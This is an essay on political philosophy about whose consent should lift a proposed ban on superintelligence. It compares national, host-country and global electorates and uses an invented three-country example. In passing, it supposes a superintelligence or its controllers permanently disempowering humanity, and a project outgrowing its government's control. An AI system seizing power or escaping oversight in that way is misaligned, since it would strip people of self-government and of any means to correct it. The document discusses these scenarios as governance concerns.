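# Whose consent should count in deciding whether to build superintelligence: national, developer-country and global publics

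## What "strong public buy-in" asks for and whose support it leaves undefined

Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, including research, persuasion and strategy. Nobody has built it, but several of the largest AI companies aim to, and people who fear the result have begun asking governments to forbid it. The best-known request is the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence, released in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that stays in force until two conditions hold. Scientists must broadly agree that development "will be done safely and controllably", and the project must have "strong public buy-in".

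The text was circulating by 22 October, when plex copied it to a discussion forum in *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025). Early signatories included the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, as well as Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Soon after the release, the blogger thezvi counted 32,214 names in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) gives a figure of about 68,000 for late 2025.

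The second condition is hard to apply because FLI did not say what share of people would make buy-in "strong", or whether a vote, a survey or a specially chosen assembly should measure it. FLI also did not define the public, so the wording could mean a majority of Americans, a majority in every country or a majority of humanity.

FLI's press release for the launch, which its website now dates to March 2026, also leaves the public undefined. Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026) reproduced the statement and defined superintelligence slightly more loosely ("most" cognitive tasks, where the statement's preamble has "essentially all"), but did not specify whose buy-in was needed. The poll FLI published alongside it, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), covered 2,000 adults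 in the United States, 64% of whom wanted superhuman AI delayed until proven safe or never developed. In the press release, FLI co-founder Anthony Aguirre nonetheless presented this US poll as a consultation of humanity, saying "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK" and adding that FLI had. A commenter under the forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* also extrapolated from the polling, writing, "I imagine global public opinion is similar".

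### What the organisers have said since

Max Tegmark, FLI's president, came closest to defining whose support was needed, within days of the release. In an interview with The World, *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025), he objected to leaving the decision to unelected technologists in San Francisco and said that "everybody" needed a say. He was contrasting "everybody" with a handful of engineers, so a referendum in the United States alone would also have met his objection, even though the word sounds global.

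Tegmark was more forthcoming a few weeks later in a podcast debate, The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, with Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who opposed the statement. Tegmark said the statement's vagueness was deliberate, "a feature". He argued that people first agree that something must stop, which creates political will, and lawmakers then work out the definitions. Elsewhere, thezvi recounts, he gave the example of child labour, saying that campaigners could demand a ban before anyone had defined "child" or "labour".

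This is a fair defence of leaving "superintelligence" loosely defined, but it works less well for "public". Defining "child" doesn't change whom a legislature answers to, but when a legislature decides who counts as the "public", its own voters are already in charge of the question. Tegmark's examples in the debate were national. He cited polls of Americans, and his model regulator, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), approves a medicine when it judges that the net effect on the American people is good.

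Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a list of principles from a meeting in New Orleans, repeats both conditions and separately demands "democratic support" for decisions about AI's role in transforming work and society. It does not specify whose support would count as democratic. The accompanying survey, Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), again sampled only the United States, with 1,004 likely voters. In September 2026, Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, called on "every country" to license AI developers and halt the most dangerous work. This concerns which governments should act, and can't easily be read as a rule about whose consent ends a ban.

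At least one signatory has a definite view on whose support is needed. They explain in *The perpetual technological cage* that they signed because building superintelligence without a "global consensus" would spread the risks over everyone while the benefits went to the United States, China or both. That is a reason to count the whole world, but the other signatories did not put their names to it.

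### Who decides now

A frontier developer is an organisation, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains AI models at or near the most capable level. A host country is one under whose jurisdiction such a developer works. These companies currently decide what to build, within any limits their host governments impose.

Harvard's Ash Center (2024) wrote that "a few people at very few companies" were making the choice to build artificial general intelligence (AI that roughly matches people in every area), and called this undemocratic. Tegmark said in the 2025 debate that a US company that had built superintelligence could release it without breaking any law. Ball partly disagreed, saying that courts could still hold the company liable for harm, but he conceded that lawsuits do little about a catastrophe whose cost exceeds everything the company owns.

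Host governments could change this. Other governments have weaker tools, such as shutting a company out of their markets, a measure Aguirre recommends. At the United Nations in September 2026, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 governments in declaring that humans must keep control of AI, but President Trump, whose government has jurisdiction over all three companies just named, rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The White House was already unsympathetic when FLI released its statement a year earlier. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* noted that the White House's science-policy director had recently dismissed talk of existential risk.

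### Three electorates and one set of opinions

For the second condition, the electorate is the people whose support counts, whether they express it through a vote, a survey or an assembly. There are three main options for who they are.

- The every-country electorate is each country's public counted separately, with a majority sought in each.
- The host-country electorate is only the publics of host countries, pooled or counted one by one.
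- The global electorate is all the world's people counted as one body, each with equal weight.

An invented example shows how much they can differ. Suppose a ban on superintelligence is in force in a world of three countries, Arden, Brell and Corin, and every frontier developer is in Arden. Pollsters ask everyone whether to lift the ban, and ask again five years later. The proposal passes if more than half support it.

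| Country | People | In favour of lifting, first survey | In favour, five years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arden (host) | 30 million | 60% | 60% |
| Brell | 60 million | 40% | 48% |
| Corin | 10 million | 70% | 70% |
| All three pooled | 100 million | 49% | 53.8% |

At the first survey, the host-country electorate lifts the ban, since Arden is in favour. The global electorate keeps it, because only 49 million of its 100 million people favour lifting it. The every-country electorate also keeps it, because Brell has no majority for lifting it. Five years later, opinion in Brell has shifted by eight points and opinion elsewhere has not changed. The global electorate now lifts the ban too, but the every-country electorate still keeps it.

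Whatever the numbers, if every country has a majority in favour, the pooled world and the hosts must have one too. The every-country electorate can therefore never lift a ban that either of the others would keep. Between the hosts and the world, either can be in favour while the other is against. If Brell had been the host, the second survey would have found a majority in favour in the world (53.8%) but not in the host (48%).

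The threshold matters as well. If "strong" means two thirds, all three electorates keep the ban in both surveys, so the choice of electorate doesn't change the outcome. That choice starts to matter when support reaches the threshold in at least one of them.

### Consent to what

People who speak of public consent to superintelligence may mean consent to any of three decisions, and consent to one does not imply consent to the next.

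A country may decide to permit development on its own territory, which is close to what several signatories seem to want. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said in FLI's press release that the statement only proposed requiring adequate safety measures and was not a ban in the usual sense. Tegmark made a similar argument in the debate, proposing that companies be required to show a regulator that a powerful system stays under control. Ball reasonably observed that this was a licensing regime and no longer a ban on superintelligence. The obvious public for such a national law is the citizens to whom the legislature answers, but a superintelligence licensed in one country would also affect people elsewhere.

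Lifting an international ban is different because the decision could rest with only a few of the countries it binds. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, which it describes as the centres of most frontier development. The coalition would forbid training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations and monitor those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. Inspectors would track the specialised chips that large runs need. Under the proposal, as many countries as possible would join, but few parties could change the terms, so that the agreement can adapt quickly. The United States and China would be the initial members of the governing council, so at first those two governments could relax a ban that applied to many countries.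 Any public that wanted a say would have to get it through one of them.

The remaining decision is whether to authorise a particular project. Someone might accept superintelligence in principle but reject a project because of the company running it, the safety evidence or the way the proceeds would be divided. Ball argued that even a ban would lead to this decision, because researchers cannot establish that a superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of one. He thinks one specially sanctioned group would end up doing that work, perhaps under "a global governmental cartel". If he is right, the public would face a choice about that group and its powers, which a survey question about superintelligence in general does not cover.

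FLI's 2025 statement requires scientific consensus that development "will be done" safely, while its 2026 declaration says "can be done". Experts can judge from the state of the science whether safe development is possible, but to judge whether it will happen they need to know who is doing the work and how. The 2025 wording therefore suggests that the scientific consensus must be about an actual project. FLI has not said whether public buy-in must be as well.

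### What the default does

Under FLI's proposal, the ban stays until the conditions are met. Indecision and indifference keep it in place just as opposition does, because a person who answers "don't know" has not bought in. The people whose support counts can therefore keep the ban going by withholding it, while everyone else has no influence on whether the ban ends.

In the invented world, under the host-country electorate, only Arden's 30 million people decide, and the other 70 million have no say. Under the every-country electorate, the 31.2 million people in Brell who do not favour lifting the ban at the second survey keep it in place, even though 53.8 million people across the three countries favour lifting it. In Corin, just 5 million people, half the population, could keep the ban in place for all 100 million by withholding support.

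All of this reverses if the default is development rather than prohibition. That is the case today, since no general prohibition exists and those who want one have to win support for it first. If a ban required a majority in every country, a single reluctant country could block it, so the rule that looks most cautious would be the most favourable to building. Ball pointed out that the American constitution deliberately makes new laws hard to pass; with development as the default, that difficulty favours developers. FLI wants the burden to fall on those who want to build, and its statement doesn't require any public to approve the ban before it starts.

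The case for this asymmetry is that a society that waits too long can still build superintelligence later, whereas one that loses control of it may, as Tegmark argued, have no chance to regulate afterwards. Ball answers that waiting would give up large benefits and that the evidence for the catastrophe is thin. They disagree about how hard the ban should be to lift, and even if Tegmark is entirely right about that, it doesn't settle whether Brell should have a vote.

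A commenter on thezvi's post objected that no technology, from fire to cellphones, had ever met the two conditions, and that the ban would last more or less forever. This is a serious worry if each of the UN's 193 member states must produce a majority, but much less of one if two host countries are enough. Polling cannot settle which rule to use because the pollster must first decide whom to ask, which political theorists call the boundary problem.

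## Deciding what gives a person a claim to be counted

A vote needs an electorate before it can begin. Suppose Arden, Brell and Corin, the three countries of the invented example, hold a referendum on who should decide whether to lift the ban. If only Arden's 30 million people vote, they may well keep the decision for themselves. If all three countries vote, the 70 million people outside Arden can take it from them. A further referendum to choose between these two electorates would need its own electorate, and so would any referendum held to choose that one.

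The political theorist Frederick Whelan described this regress in 1983. He concluded that democratic theory cannot resolve disputes about boundaries, because a group has to exist before it can make decisions democratically. The democratic theorist Robert Dahl had complained in 1970 that the great political philosophers almost totally neglected the question. Arrhenius's *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered* illustrates it with the Good Friday Agreement, which went to referendums in Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland, while the people of Great Britain were represented only by their government. An old-style Unionist and an Irish nationalist could both be committed democrats and still disagree about who should vote. The Unionist would have preferred a vote across the United Kingdom, or perhaps in Northern Ireland alone, and the nationalist would have dismissed such boundaries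 as gerrymandering.

The economist Joseph Schumpeter was content to let every people define itself. *The boundary problem in democratic theory* (Song, 2012) recounts Dahl's objection that this view would count the American South as democratic while it kept black people from voting and, arguably, Britain at the end of the eighteenth century, when one adult in twenty could vote. Under Schumpeter's rule, Arden would also be right by definition if it declared its own citizens to be the public.

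Arrhenius thinks the regress rests on a mistake. To find out who is affected by a decision, people need evidence about its consequences and a theory of which consequences matter, and they don't need to vote on either. He draws a comparison with utilitarians, who believe that the right act is the one that maximises well-being but don't decide what well-being is by asking which definition would maximise it. In a 2004 draft, *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, he added that the regress stops anyway once everybody is included, but he later withdrew this claim because the group might not grow at each step.

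This answers Whelan's logical point well, but a practical problem remains. If Arden and Brell disagree about who is affected, someone's view has to prevail. They have less to disagree about than usual when the decision is about superintelligence. Tegmark and Ball disagree about the danger, but on either view superintelligence would change nearly everyone's life. Someone would have to expect it to be a fairly minor product to argue that the decision concerns only Arden.

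### Being affected

Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem* (Miller 2020) traces the principle's appeal to two kinds of case. Parliaments that women could not vote for made laws that deeply affected women, and states sometimes build dangerous things next to their neighbours. Arrhenius notes that Sweden's Barsebäck nuclear plant stood just across the water from Copenhagen, within 40 kilometres of the entire city. Swedes chose the site through their parliament, and Danes had hardly any influence, though they would arguably have borne most of the harm from a serious accident.

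He also imagines a US government that can test a nuclear bomb over Nevada, where the fallout would kill Americans, or beside the Mexican border, where the wind would carry it to Mexicans. The government holds a referendum, and Americans vote for the border. If citizens are the only people who count, nothing was wrong with that vote.

Miller points out that such examples don't prove the principle, because other principles can explain some of them. Women had to obey the laws, so a principle that counts everyone bound by a law would also have included them. It would not have included the Danes, who did not have to obey Swedish law.

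*Democratically Binding* (Goodin 2011) restates Goodin's 2007 argument, which takes the principle to its limit. The argument starts by counting only the people whom a decision actually affects. Who they are depends on what the voters decide, since people in Brell may die if the ban goes but will carry on as before if it stays. What the voters decide depends in turn on who votes, which the principle was supposed to settle. To avoid this circularity, Goodin counts everyone who would probably be affected by any possible outcome. Whoever sets the agenda also has power over people, so he extends this to any outcome of any possible agenda. Almost everyone in the world then qualifies to vote on almost every decision, and he ends with a single worldwide electorate voting on everything.

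A few people with nothing at stake would be included, but Goodin thinks they do no harm because they would vote at random and not change the result. This argument relies on the strong assumption that people vote purely on their interests. He concedes that his ideal may be politically impossible, and perhaps even undesirable to pursue while people's concern for strangers is so limited.

Arrhenius escapes the circle without giving everyone a vote on everything. He counts a person as affected when the available options differ in value for that person, whichever option wins. If one policy would take ten units of whatever matters from a group and another would take nothing, the group has ten units at stake before anyone votes. The options themselves therefore determine who should vote. Icelanders have no claim to a say over the school curriculum in Waco, Texas, but they may have a claim to a say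 over the teachers' use of hairspray if it destroys the ozone layer.

For superintelligence, it makes no difference whether Goodin's or Arrhenius's version is right, because both produce a global electorate. The usual complaint about Goodin's version is that it would give people in Brell a vote on Arden's bus routes. But people in Brell have their lives at stake in the decision to lift the ban, so Arrhenius's narrower version would also give them a vote on it.

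His version also gives people influence in proportion to their stakes, and perhaps to the probability that those stakes are real. If the danger is death for everyone, this comes close to one person, one vote, whether the probability is 1% or 50%, because everyone shares the risk equally. The benefits would be less even. Arden's people would have more to gain from the taxes it would collect, but people in either country would also have more to gain if they had a serious illness that a superintelligence might cure. Nobody can measure all this, so equal weights are easier to defend than invented ones. Proportional weights also need not favour the hosts. Song observes that they would give many Latin Americans more say than US citizens over some American trade decisions.

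### Being considered and having a vote

The standard counterexample comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick. Four men propose to a woman, and her answer will greatly affect all of them, but nobody thinks the five should vote on whom she marries. Similarly, a hiring decision affects the job candidates more than anyone else, but they don't sit on the hiring committee.

Miller concludes that having interests at stake usually entitles a person to due consideration, meaning that whoever decides must give those interests fair weight. A right to participate needs a further reason. Valentini (2024), in *Who Should Decide?*, separates the questions of who should make a decision, how they should make it, and what they should decide. On her account, being affected often bears on how a decision should be made, but only sometimes on who should make it. Even its bearing on how may be limited. A hiring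 committee owes candidates fair and professional treatment, but it should not choose the one whom rejection would disappoint most.

Arrhenius replies that a say can take many forms, including a vote, a veto, or only a chance to be heard. The woman has a veto over her own marriage, and her suitors may send flowers and poems, which she is free to ignore. This reply saves the principle but weakens it. Miller objects to a similar argument by other defenders, saying that presenting one's credentials to a committee is not taking part in its decision. If it were, the Danes' freedom to lobby Swedish politicians might have been all the say they were due over Barsebäck, and the principle would require little.

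Most of the reasons the counterexamples are convincing don't apply when everyone's life is at stake. The woman is deciding about her own life, and the rejected suitors lose something they hoped for but never had, whereas people in Brell would lose their lives. A developer owns its chips, but owning something dangerous doesn't usually include a right to endanger other people. Nozick also asked whether the animals living in a moose's antlers should get a binding vote on whether it crosses a lake to better pasture. Arrhenius answers that they should have a vote, and perhaps a veto, if the crossing is a matter of life or death for them and the moose would gain only better pasture.

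Hiring committees exclude candidates for another reason, which is that candidates would bias a judgement that ought to be impartial. That works because some people in the department are not applying for the job, but everyone has a stake in whether superintelligence is built. Arden's voters would face the same danger as everyone else, and would also have a share of the profits to think about.

Part of the objection still holds. Patients waiting for a transplant don't vote on who gets the next kidney, though their lives depend on it, and most people accept this. Considering people's interests without giving them a vote can be enough when, as with these patients, the doctors who decide follow published rules, gain nothing from the choice and have to answer for mistakes. Arden's government would meet none of these conditions towards Brell, since it has money at stake, people in Brell can't remove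 it from office, and a fatal mistake would leave nobody to hold it responsible. Doctors can also safely assume that patients want to live, whereas people may disagree about how much danger a cure for cancer is worth, and the simplest way to find out what they think is to ask them.

Having a vote may still protect people badly. Miller warns that adding a minority to an electorate can leave the result unchanged, or even harden the majority against the minority. Corin, with a tenth of the invented world's people, would lose any vote in which the other two countries agreed. Goodin favours a worldwide electorate but thinks there are things no electorate may do. He argues that any reason for counting votes is also a reason to keep genocide off the ballot. It seems to follow that if building superintelligence were likely to kill everyone, 53.8 million people could not authorise it on behalf of the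 other 46.2 million. Yet governments routinely impose small risks of death, for example by licensing reactors, and they could license nothing if every person had to agree.

There must therefore be a level of danger above which a majority may no longer decide. FLI's other condition, scientific consensus on safety, roughly sets such a limit. Some theorists value democracy mainly because many people judging together find the right answer, and Arrhenius notes that on their view the electorate should consist of people likely to judge correctly. That is a sensible way to choose who assesses the safety evidence, but a poor way to choose who decides whether the remaining risk is worth taking, because that decision also depends on what people value.

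Children and future people have interests at stake but cannot vote. Goodin reads the all-affected principle as protecting interests, so a guardian can act for someone who is too young. Some reformers would give parents extra votes to cast for their children. A survey of adults has no such votes, so anyone who relies on it must assume that parents answered partly for their families. Guardianship works less well for people born centuries from now, because we know and care less about each later generation. Goodin would protect them through legal limits on what today's majorities may do. Tännsjö argues in *Future People, the All Affected Principle* that we cannot affect people who live several generations later, so excluding them doesn't breach the principle. Extinction makes the puzzle harder, since it would leave no future people to exclude. No definition of the electorate can include future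 people in any case, so concern for them is better expressed in how safe the project must be or how large a majority it needs.

### Being subjected

The all-subjected principle is narrower, at least at first sight. Dahl's 1989 version, which Miller quotes, would include "all adults subject to the binding collective decisions of the association". Being subject to a decision can mean having a legal duty to obey it, or facing someone who will enforce it by threatening punishment. Most people living under a government are subject to its decisions in both senses. The argument for the principle starts from personal autonomy. Someone who threatens me into acting uses me as an instrument of his will, and a vote gives me some, though never complete, protection against domination.

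In *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, Abizadeh (2008) applied this reasoning to immigration. A state that keeps foreigners out by force coerces them, so it owes a justification to them as well as to its own citizens. Song explains that the democratic version of the principle requires giving them a real opportunity to take part or be represented, not just an argument they could reasonably accept. Abizadeh concludes that the electorate is "inherently unbounded".

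Miller's *Why Immigration Controls Are Not Coercive* (2010) replies to Abizadeh that preventing someone from doing something differs from coercing them. A locked door keeps me out of one house but leaves me free to do other things, while a gunman can make me do what he wants. Another response, *Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders*, limits the right to democratic justification to people who are subject to coercion involuntarily and indefinitely.

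In 2016 Goodin argued that this principle also extends to people across the world. States make laws against terrorism and drug trafficking that apply wherever the crime takes place, so many foreigners are formally subject to them. Arrhenius adds that everyone is bound by South African law, in the sense that anyone who went there and broke it could be prosecuted. Miller is not persuaded, and remarks that few non-Americans will have known before reading Goodin that the United States could charge them with such crimes. He thinks being subject to a state's laws earns a person a vote only when it actually shapes their life by opening some options and closing others. He would prefer states to cooperate against cross-border crime and stop passing laws that apply worldwide.

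Valentini doubts that even real coercion gives a person a claim to a vote. The police may force out a stranger who insists on entering my apartment, but this gives him no claim to a say in whether I let him in. Similarly, a teacher has authority over her pupils without having to let them set the exam.

This principle gives odd results when Arden lifts the ban. A licence to build superintelligence requires nothing of people in Brell, so on a literal reading only those who live under Arden's laws, the host-country electorate, get a say. The ban is different, since a treaty like the one Scher and colleagues propose would forbid large training runs in every member country. People in Brell would therefore have some claim to a say in starting the ban but none in ending it. Even that claim would be weak on Miller's test, since hardly any of them would ever have trained a frontier model.

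Exposing people to a risk of death does not subject them, in the ordinary sense of the word. A threat forces people to choose between complying and suffering, whereas people can be put at risk without being told to do anything, as those who live downwind of a reactor are.

But autonomy was the reason for caring about coercion, and Valentini asks why coercion should be special when other effects can also drastically reduce a person's options. Since death removes all of a person's options, one can stretch the principle to cover a serious risk of death. Abizadeh's supporters can't object that the catastrophe may never happen, because on his view, as Song explains it, living under a threat of force is enough even if no guard ever touches you. But the stretched principle counts people because of what may happen to them, which makes it hard to tell apart from the all-affected principle. Goodin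 and Arrhenius (2024) reach a similar position in *Enfranchising all subjected*, where they find serious difficulties in even the best account of subjection to law and suggest treating the all-subjected principle as a subset of the all-affected one.

Permanent disempowerment fits the all-subjected principle much better than death does. If a superintelligence, or the people controlling it, came to rule everyone, the inhabitants of Brell would be subject to that ruler's commands involuntarily and indefinitely, with no way to escape or vote the ruler out. A defender of the narrow reading could correctly reply that their complaint would be against the new ruler, not Arden's voters. But such a ruler would be unlikely to grant them a vote, so their claim to a say is useful only if they can exercise it beforehand. The narrow reading therefore gives people a fairly good claim to a say over the risk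 of being ruled but a doubtful one over the risk of being killed. Few would defend that ordering, which is a strong reason not to rely on the principle alone.

### Belonging to the same state

Song argues that democracy should happen within existing states because they can meet the conditions it needs to work. Members of a democracy must have equal rights and a roughly equal chance to influence decisions, and a state can enforce those rights and reduce the inequalities of money and knowledge that distort influence. Members also need enough solidarity to listen to each other and compromise, and representatives need to know whom they answer to. Both rival principles could require a new electorate for every decision, and Song expects that people would then spend most of their energy arguing about who gets a say. A permanent worldwide electorate would avoid that, but its size would dilute each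 person's voice. She notes that turnout is highest in very small countries.

Miller also argues that equality favours a stable group whose members have closely connected interests. In a single vote the majority usually gets its way and the minority gets nothing, but over a long series of votes each member can expect to be on the winning side more often than not, provided the same majority doesn't win every time. Solidarity makes people willing to comply when they lose. Existing states often have both this kind of membership and solidarity.

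The imaginary referendum on nuclear fallout is an especially hard case for this view, because Americans might vote with perfect equality and solidarity to poison Mexicans. Song recognizes that powerful states do great harm abroad, and she keeps the affected and coerced principles as supplements that can adjust the boundaries a state has drawn. For instance, she would use them to support votes for resident non-citizens. It is less clear how far they could apply to people who live elsewhere.

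A decision on superintelligence weakens Miller's argument more than Song's. People usually accept losing an election because they may win a later one. But a vote to build something that may kill or permanently disempower everyone could be the last that matters, so this reason fails for the losers in Arden, the host country, as well as for people outside it. Miller's preference for people with connected interests also unexpectedly favors a global public, because extinction would join the interests of all human beings more completely than a shared tax system or health service joins those of citizens.

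Song's concerns are mostly about continuous self-government, with parties, representatives and a welfare state. FLI's condition requires only public support on one question, which is much less demanding. Still, she is probably right that people know less about issues that cross borders than about their own country's affairs, and an uninformed answer is weak evidence of consent. Trust also matters, because if a worldwide majority voted to keep the ban, Arden's government would have to obey people who have no vote in its next election. Critics of a global electorate go further and deny that a global people exists.

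### Choosing among the principles

Miller believes that theorists have concentrated too much on the constituency, meaning who votes. He says a boundary must also settle the domain, which is where and to whom decisions apply, and the scope, which is the range of issues the body may decide. Oxford City Council, for example, decides on rubbish collection in Oxford but has no power over health services, and this is not obviously undemocratic. Ideally, a group decides matters that are properly its own, for an area that it alone inhabits. When the constituency, domain and scope do not match in this way, changing any of them may help.

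When Arden licenses a superintelligence, its citizens form the constituency and its law applies only at home, but the consequences reach everyone. Enlarging the constituency leads to the global electorate. Shrinking the domain would mean keeping the effects of superintelligence inside Arden, which is hard to imagine. The remaining option is to reduce the scope of Arden's democracy by moving this issue from the national agenda to an international body. Miller has some sympathy for such arrangements. He is sceptical of plans to make the United Nations democratic, and thinks rules negotiated between states can be valuable even if no public controls them directly. People in Brell would then depend on their government having a seat on that body, which most governments would at first lack under Scher and colleagues' proposal.

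Valentini gives up the search for a general principle. She treats democracy as a family of institutions that people adopt for the sake of other values, such as equality, stability and basic rights, so the right way to share power depends on the purpose and on what is feasible. She tests this on her own experience as an Italian living in Britain in 2016, when she could vote in neither the Brexit referendum nor the US presidential election. She thought the American result mattered more, even to her, but her exclusion from the British vote troubled her more.

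Her first reason is that Britain could easily have let long-term EU residents vote, whereas an American election open to everyone it affects would be unworkable. Her second is that she had moved to Britain on the understanding that she would keep the rights of an EU citizen, which she could lose in a referendum where she had no vote.

Neither being affected nor being subjected explains that difference, and both of her reasons bear on superintelligence. A binding world referendum would need the cooperation of governments that don't let their people vote freely, so nobody can fairly blame a host country for failing to hold one. But surveying people in many countries is much easier, so a host government that asked only its own citizens could not excuse itself by saying that asking anyone else was impossible.

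Her point about broken terms would apply only once a ban existed. People outside the host countries do not yet have an agreement on superintelligence for anyone to break. Once their governments had joined a treaty and given up their own projects in return for everyone else's restraint, these people would have good reason to object if two members lifted the ban alone. Valentini considers the reply that, in the British case, every EU country always had the right to leave, so the terms never changed. The same could be said here if the treaty let the council relax its limits. Countries that want their publics to count when the ban ends would have to get that into the treaty before signing, while they can still refuse.

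## Counting the publics of countries that host frontier developers

Most governments could do little to stop superintelligence, but the governments of the United States and China could do a great deal, because the companies closest to building it work under their laws. With a host-country electorate, the publics of such countries would make the decision. People who agree on this principle may still disagree about which countries qualify.

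### Drawing up the list

The narrowest approach is to list the countries where developers train the strongest models. In late 2026 these are the United States and China. China's foreign ministry described them as "two leading AI powers" in May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Including China requires a somewhat looser definition of "strongest". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent speaks of an American lead that US companies must maintain. A list of countries with the very best models would contain only the United States, which has about 4% of the world's people.

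A broader approach adds every country where a developer at or near the frontier has its head office. This brings in France, because of Mistral, and Britain, because Google DeepMind is based in London, although its parent company is Californian. Canada, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates also have organisations that train large models, so the length of the list depends on how close to the frontier a developer must be to count.

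The list could also be based on which countries supply what developers cannot do without. Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. South Korean companies make most of the specialised memory, and Japanese companies supply chemicals and equipment. "Host" is a loose term for these countries, since they need not have a frontier developer of their own, but each could obstruct developers elsewhere.

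Data centres are harder to classify because a company that loses one can often rent another, but they still matter to anyone short of chips. AsiaOne reports that in November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. A country with such a data centre could shut down a Chinese project there even if it had no AI company of its own.

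The shares below come from rounded United Nations population estimates for 2026, with 8.3 billion people in the world.

| What puts a country on the list | Countries | People | Share of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers train the strongest models there | United States, China | 1.76 billion | 21% |
| A developer at or near the frontier has its head office there | United States, China, France, Britain | 1.90 billion | 23% |
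| It supplies chips or data centres that developers cannot easily replace | United States, China, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, Netherlands | 1.98 billion | 24% |

The lists cover almost the same share of the world's population because China alone has 17% of it and the countries that appear on only some lists are small. But if an Indian company reached the frontier, the share in the first row would rise from 21% to 39%.

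The choice of list therefore has little effect on how many people count, but it does affect which countries can refuse. The list should depend on why host countries count. If they count because they can stop development, we should ask what would happen if each one refused to cooperate. A French refusal would stop Mistral but leave stronger developers unaffected. A Dutch refusal to sell lithography machines would eventually hurt nearly every developer, but only after years, because the chips already in data centres would keep working. An American refusal would affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google immediately. On this reasoning, the Netherlands has a better claim than France. France belongs on the list only if a country should answer for its own companies, however little difference they make. Taiwan also raises a diplomatic problem, because Beijing claims it as part of China and would probably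 object to a treaty that listed it separately.

Whoever draws up the list must also decide whether to pool the host countries' publics or count them separately. If the United States and China are pooled, four fifths of the pool is Chinese. The pool would then have a majority for lifting the ban if 63% of people in China wanted to lift it, even with every American opposed, and would lack one if only 37% did, even with every American in favour. Counting the two publics separately gives each a veto, so Americans could keep the ban in place for everyone. Surveys usually find people in China more hopeful about AI than Americans are, so this choice could easily decide the result.

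### When companies move

Mistral was founded in 2023, so a 2022 list of host countries would have left out France. A company can also change the list deliberately by opening a laboratory in another country. In the invented world, suppose that every developer is in Brell, where 48% of people want to lift the ban at the second survey, so the host-country electorate keeps it. One developer then opens a laboratory in Corin, where 70% want to lift the ban. If the two countries are pooled, 35.8 million of their 70 million people, or 51%, are now in favour, and the ban ends although nobody has changed their mind. Counting each country separately would prevent this, because Brell would still lack a majority, but Brell's public would lose its say if all the developers left.

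A ban makes the list of host countries harder to update. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would outlaw the large training runs that distinguish frontier developers, so there might be no such developers left when it came time to decide whether to lift the ban. The treaty would have to name the host countries at the start or define them by what they could build, for example by the number of advanced chips on their territory.

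A fixed list of countries gives companies nothing to gain by moving, but it leaves out countries that become important later. A definition based on capacity can include them, but it also lets governments gain a vote by buying chips, which is an odd thing to reward in a treaty meant to slow development. A reasonable compromise might be to list the initial hosts permanently and review additions every few years. The list could then grow, but a company whose host public had refused consent could not remove that public from the list by moving.

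### The power to refuse

The main argument for counting the publics of host countries is that their governments can enforce a public refusal with powers they already have. If the US Congress banned superintelligence, three of the leading developers would have to obey, whereas if Norway's parliament passed the same law, the companies building it would carry on as before.

Forethought's research note *AGI and World Government* (2026) supports part of this argument. It considers whether the first project to build human-level AI might grow into a de facto world government. It argues that a private company is the least likely to do so, because its government has far more force, can monitor the company and can take it over. The note also warns that progress from human-level AI to superintelligence could be very fast. If so, a host government would have to use these powers early, before the project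 became stronger than the government.

The other practical argument is that no new institution is needed, because Americans already elect the people who could pass the law. Forethought doubts that the United States would ever give up enough power for all countries to govern an AI project democratically, and fears that pushing hard for this could lead it to go ahead alone. Forethought prefers a coalition of democracies in which each country has a fixed share of the votes. That would presumably exclude China and might include democracies that host no developer, so it isn't quite an argument for counting host publics. It also concerns who should run a project, not whose approval the project needs. But anyone who wants a public to be able to stop superintelligence soon has to take these doubts about feasibility seriously.

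Feasibility is a much weaker argument in China. The government there could stop development by law, but people can't vote it out, and pollsters have difficulty finding out what they think. Because China has four fifths of the people in the narrowest list of host countries, existing institutions provide no reliable way to find out whether most of this electorate refuses, even though they could enforce a refusal.

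Forethought also argues that counting more people brings diminishing returns. Going from one ruler to a hundred million voters multiplies the number of people represented by a hundred million, while going from hundreds of millions to the whole world multiplies it only by about ten. This argument makes sense if the aim is a good range of moral views among those in charge, but much less sense if the aim is consent. Moving from the two main host countries to the whole world multiplies the electorate by less than five, but it adds 6.5 billion people whose lives would be at risk.

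### Those left outside

The obvious objection to counting only these publics is that it excludes those 6.5 billion people. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* argues that if the technology will affect people everywhere, people everywhere should have a voice. It quotes a 2016 interview in which Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said the company was planning to let "wide swaths of the world" elect representatives to a new governance board, because anyone left out would wonder why others got to decide their future. OpenAI never held such elections. The article is a polemic, and most of the surveys it cites to show that the public dislikes AI sampled only Americans, but its argument for a worldwide say doesn't depend on them.

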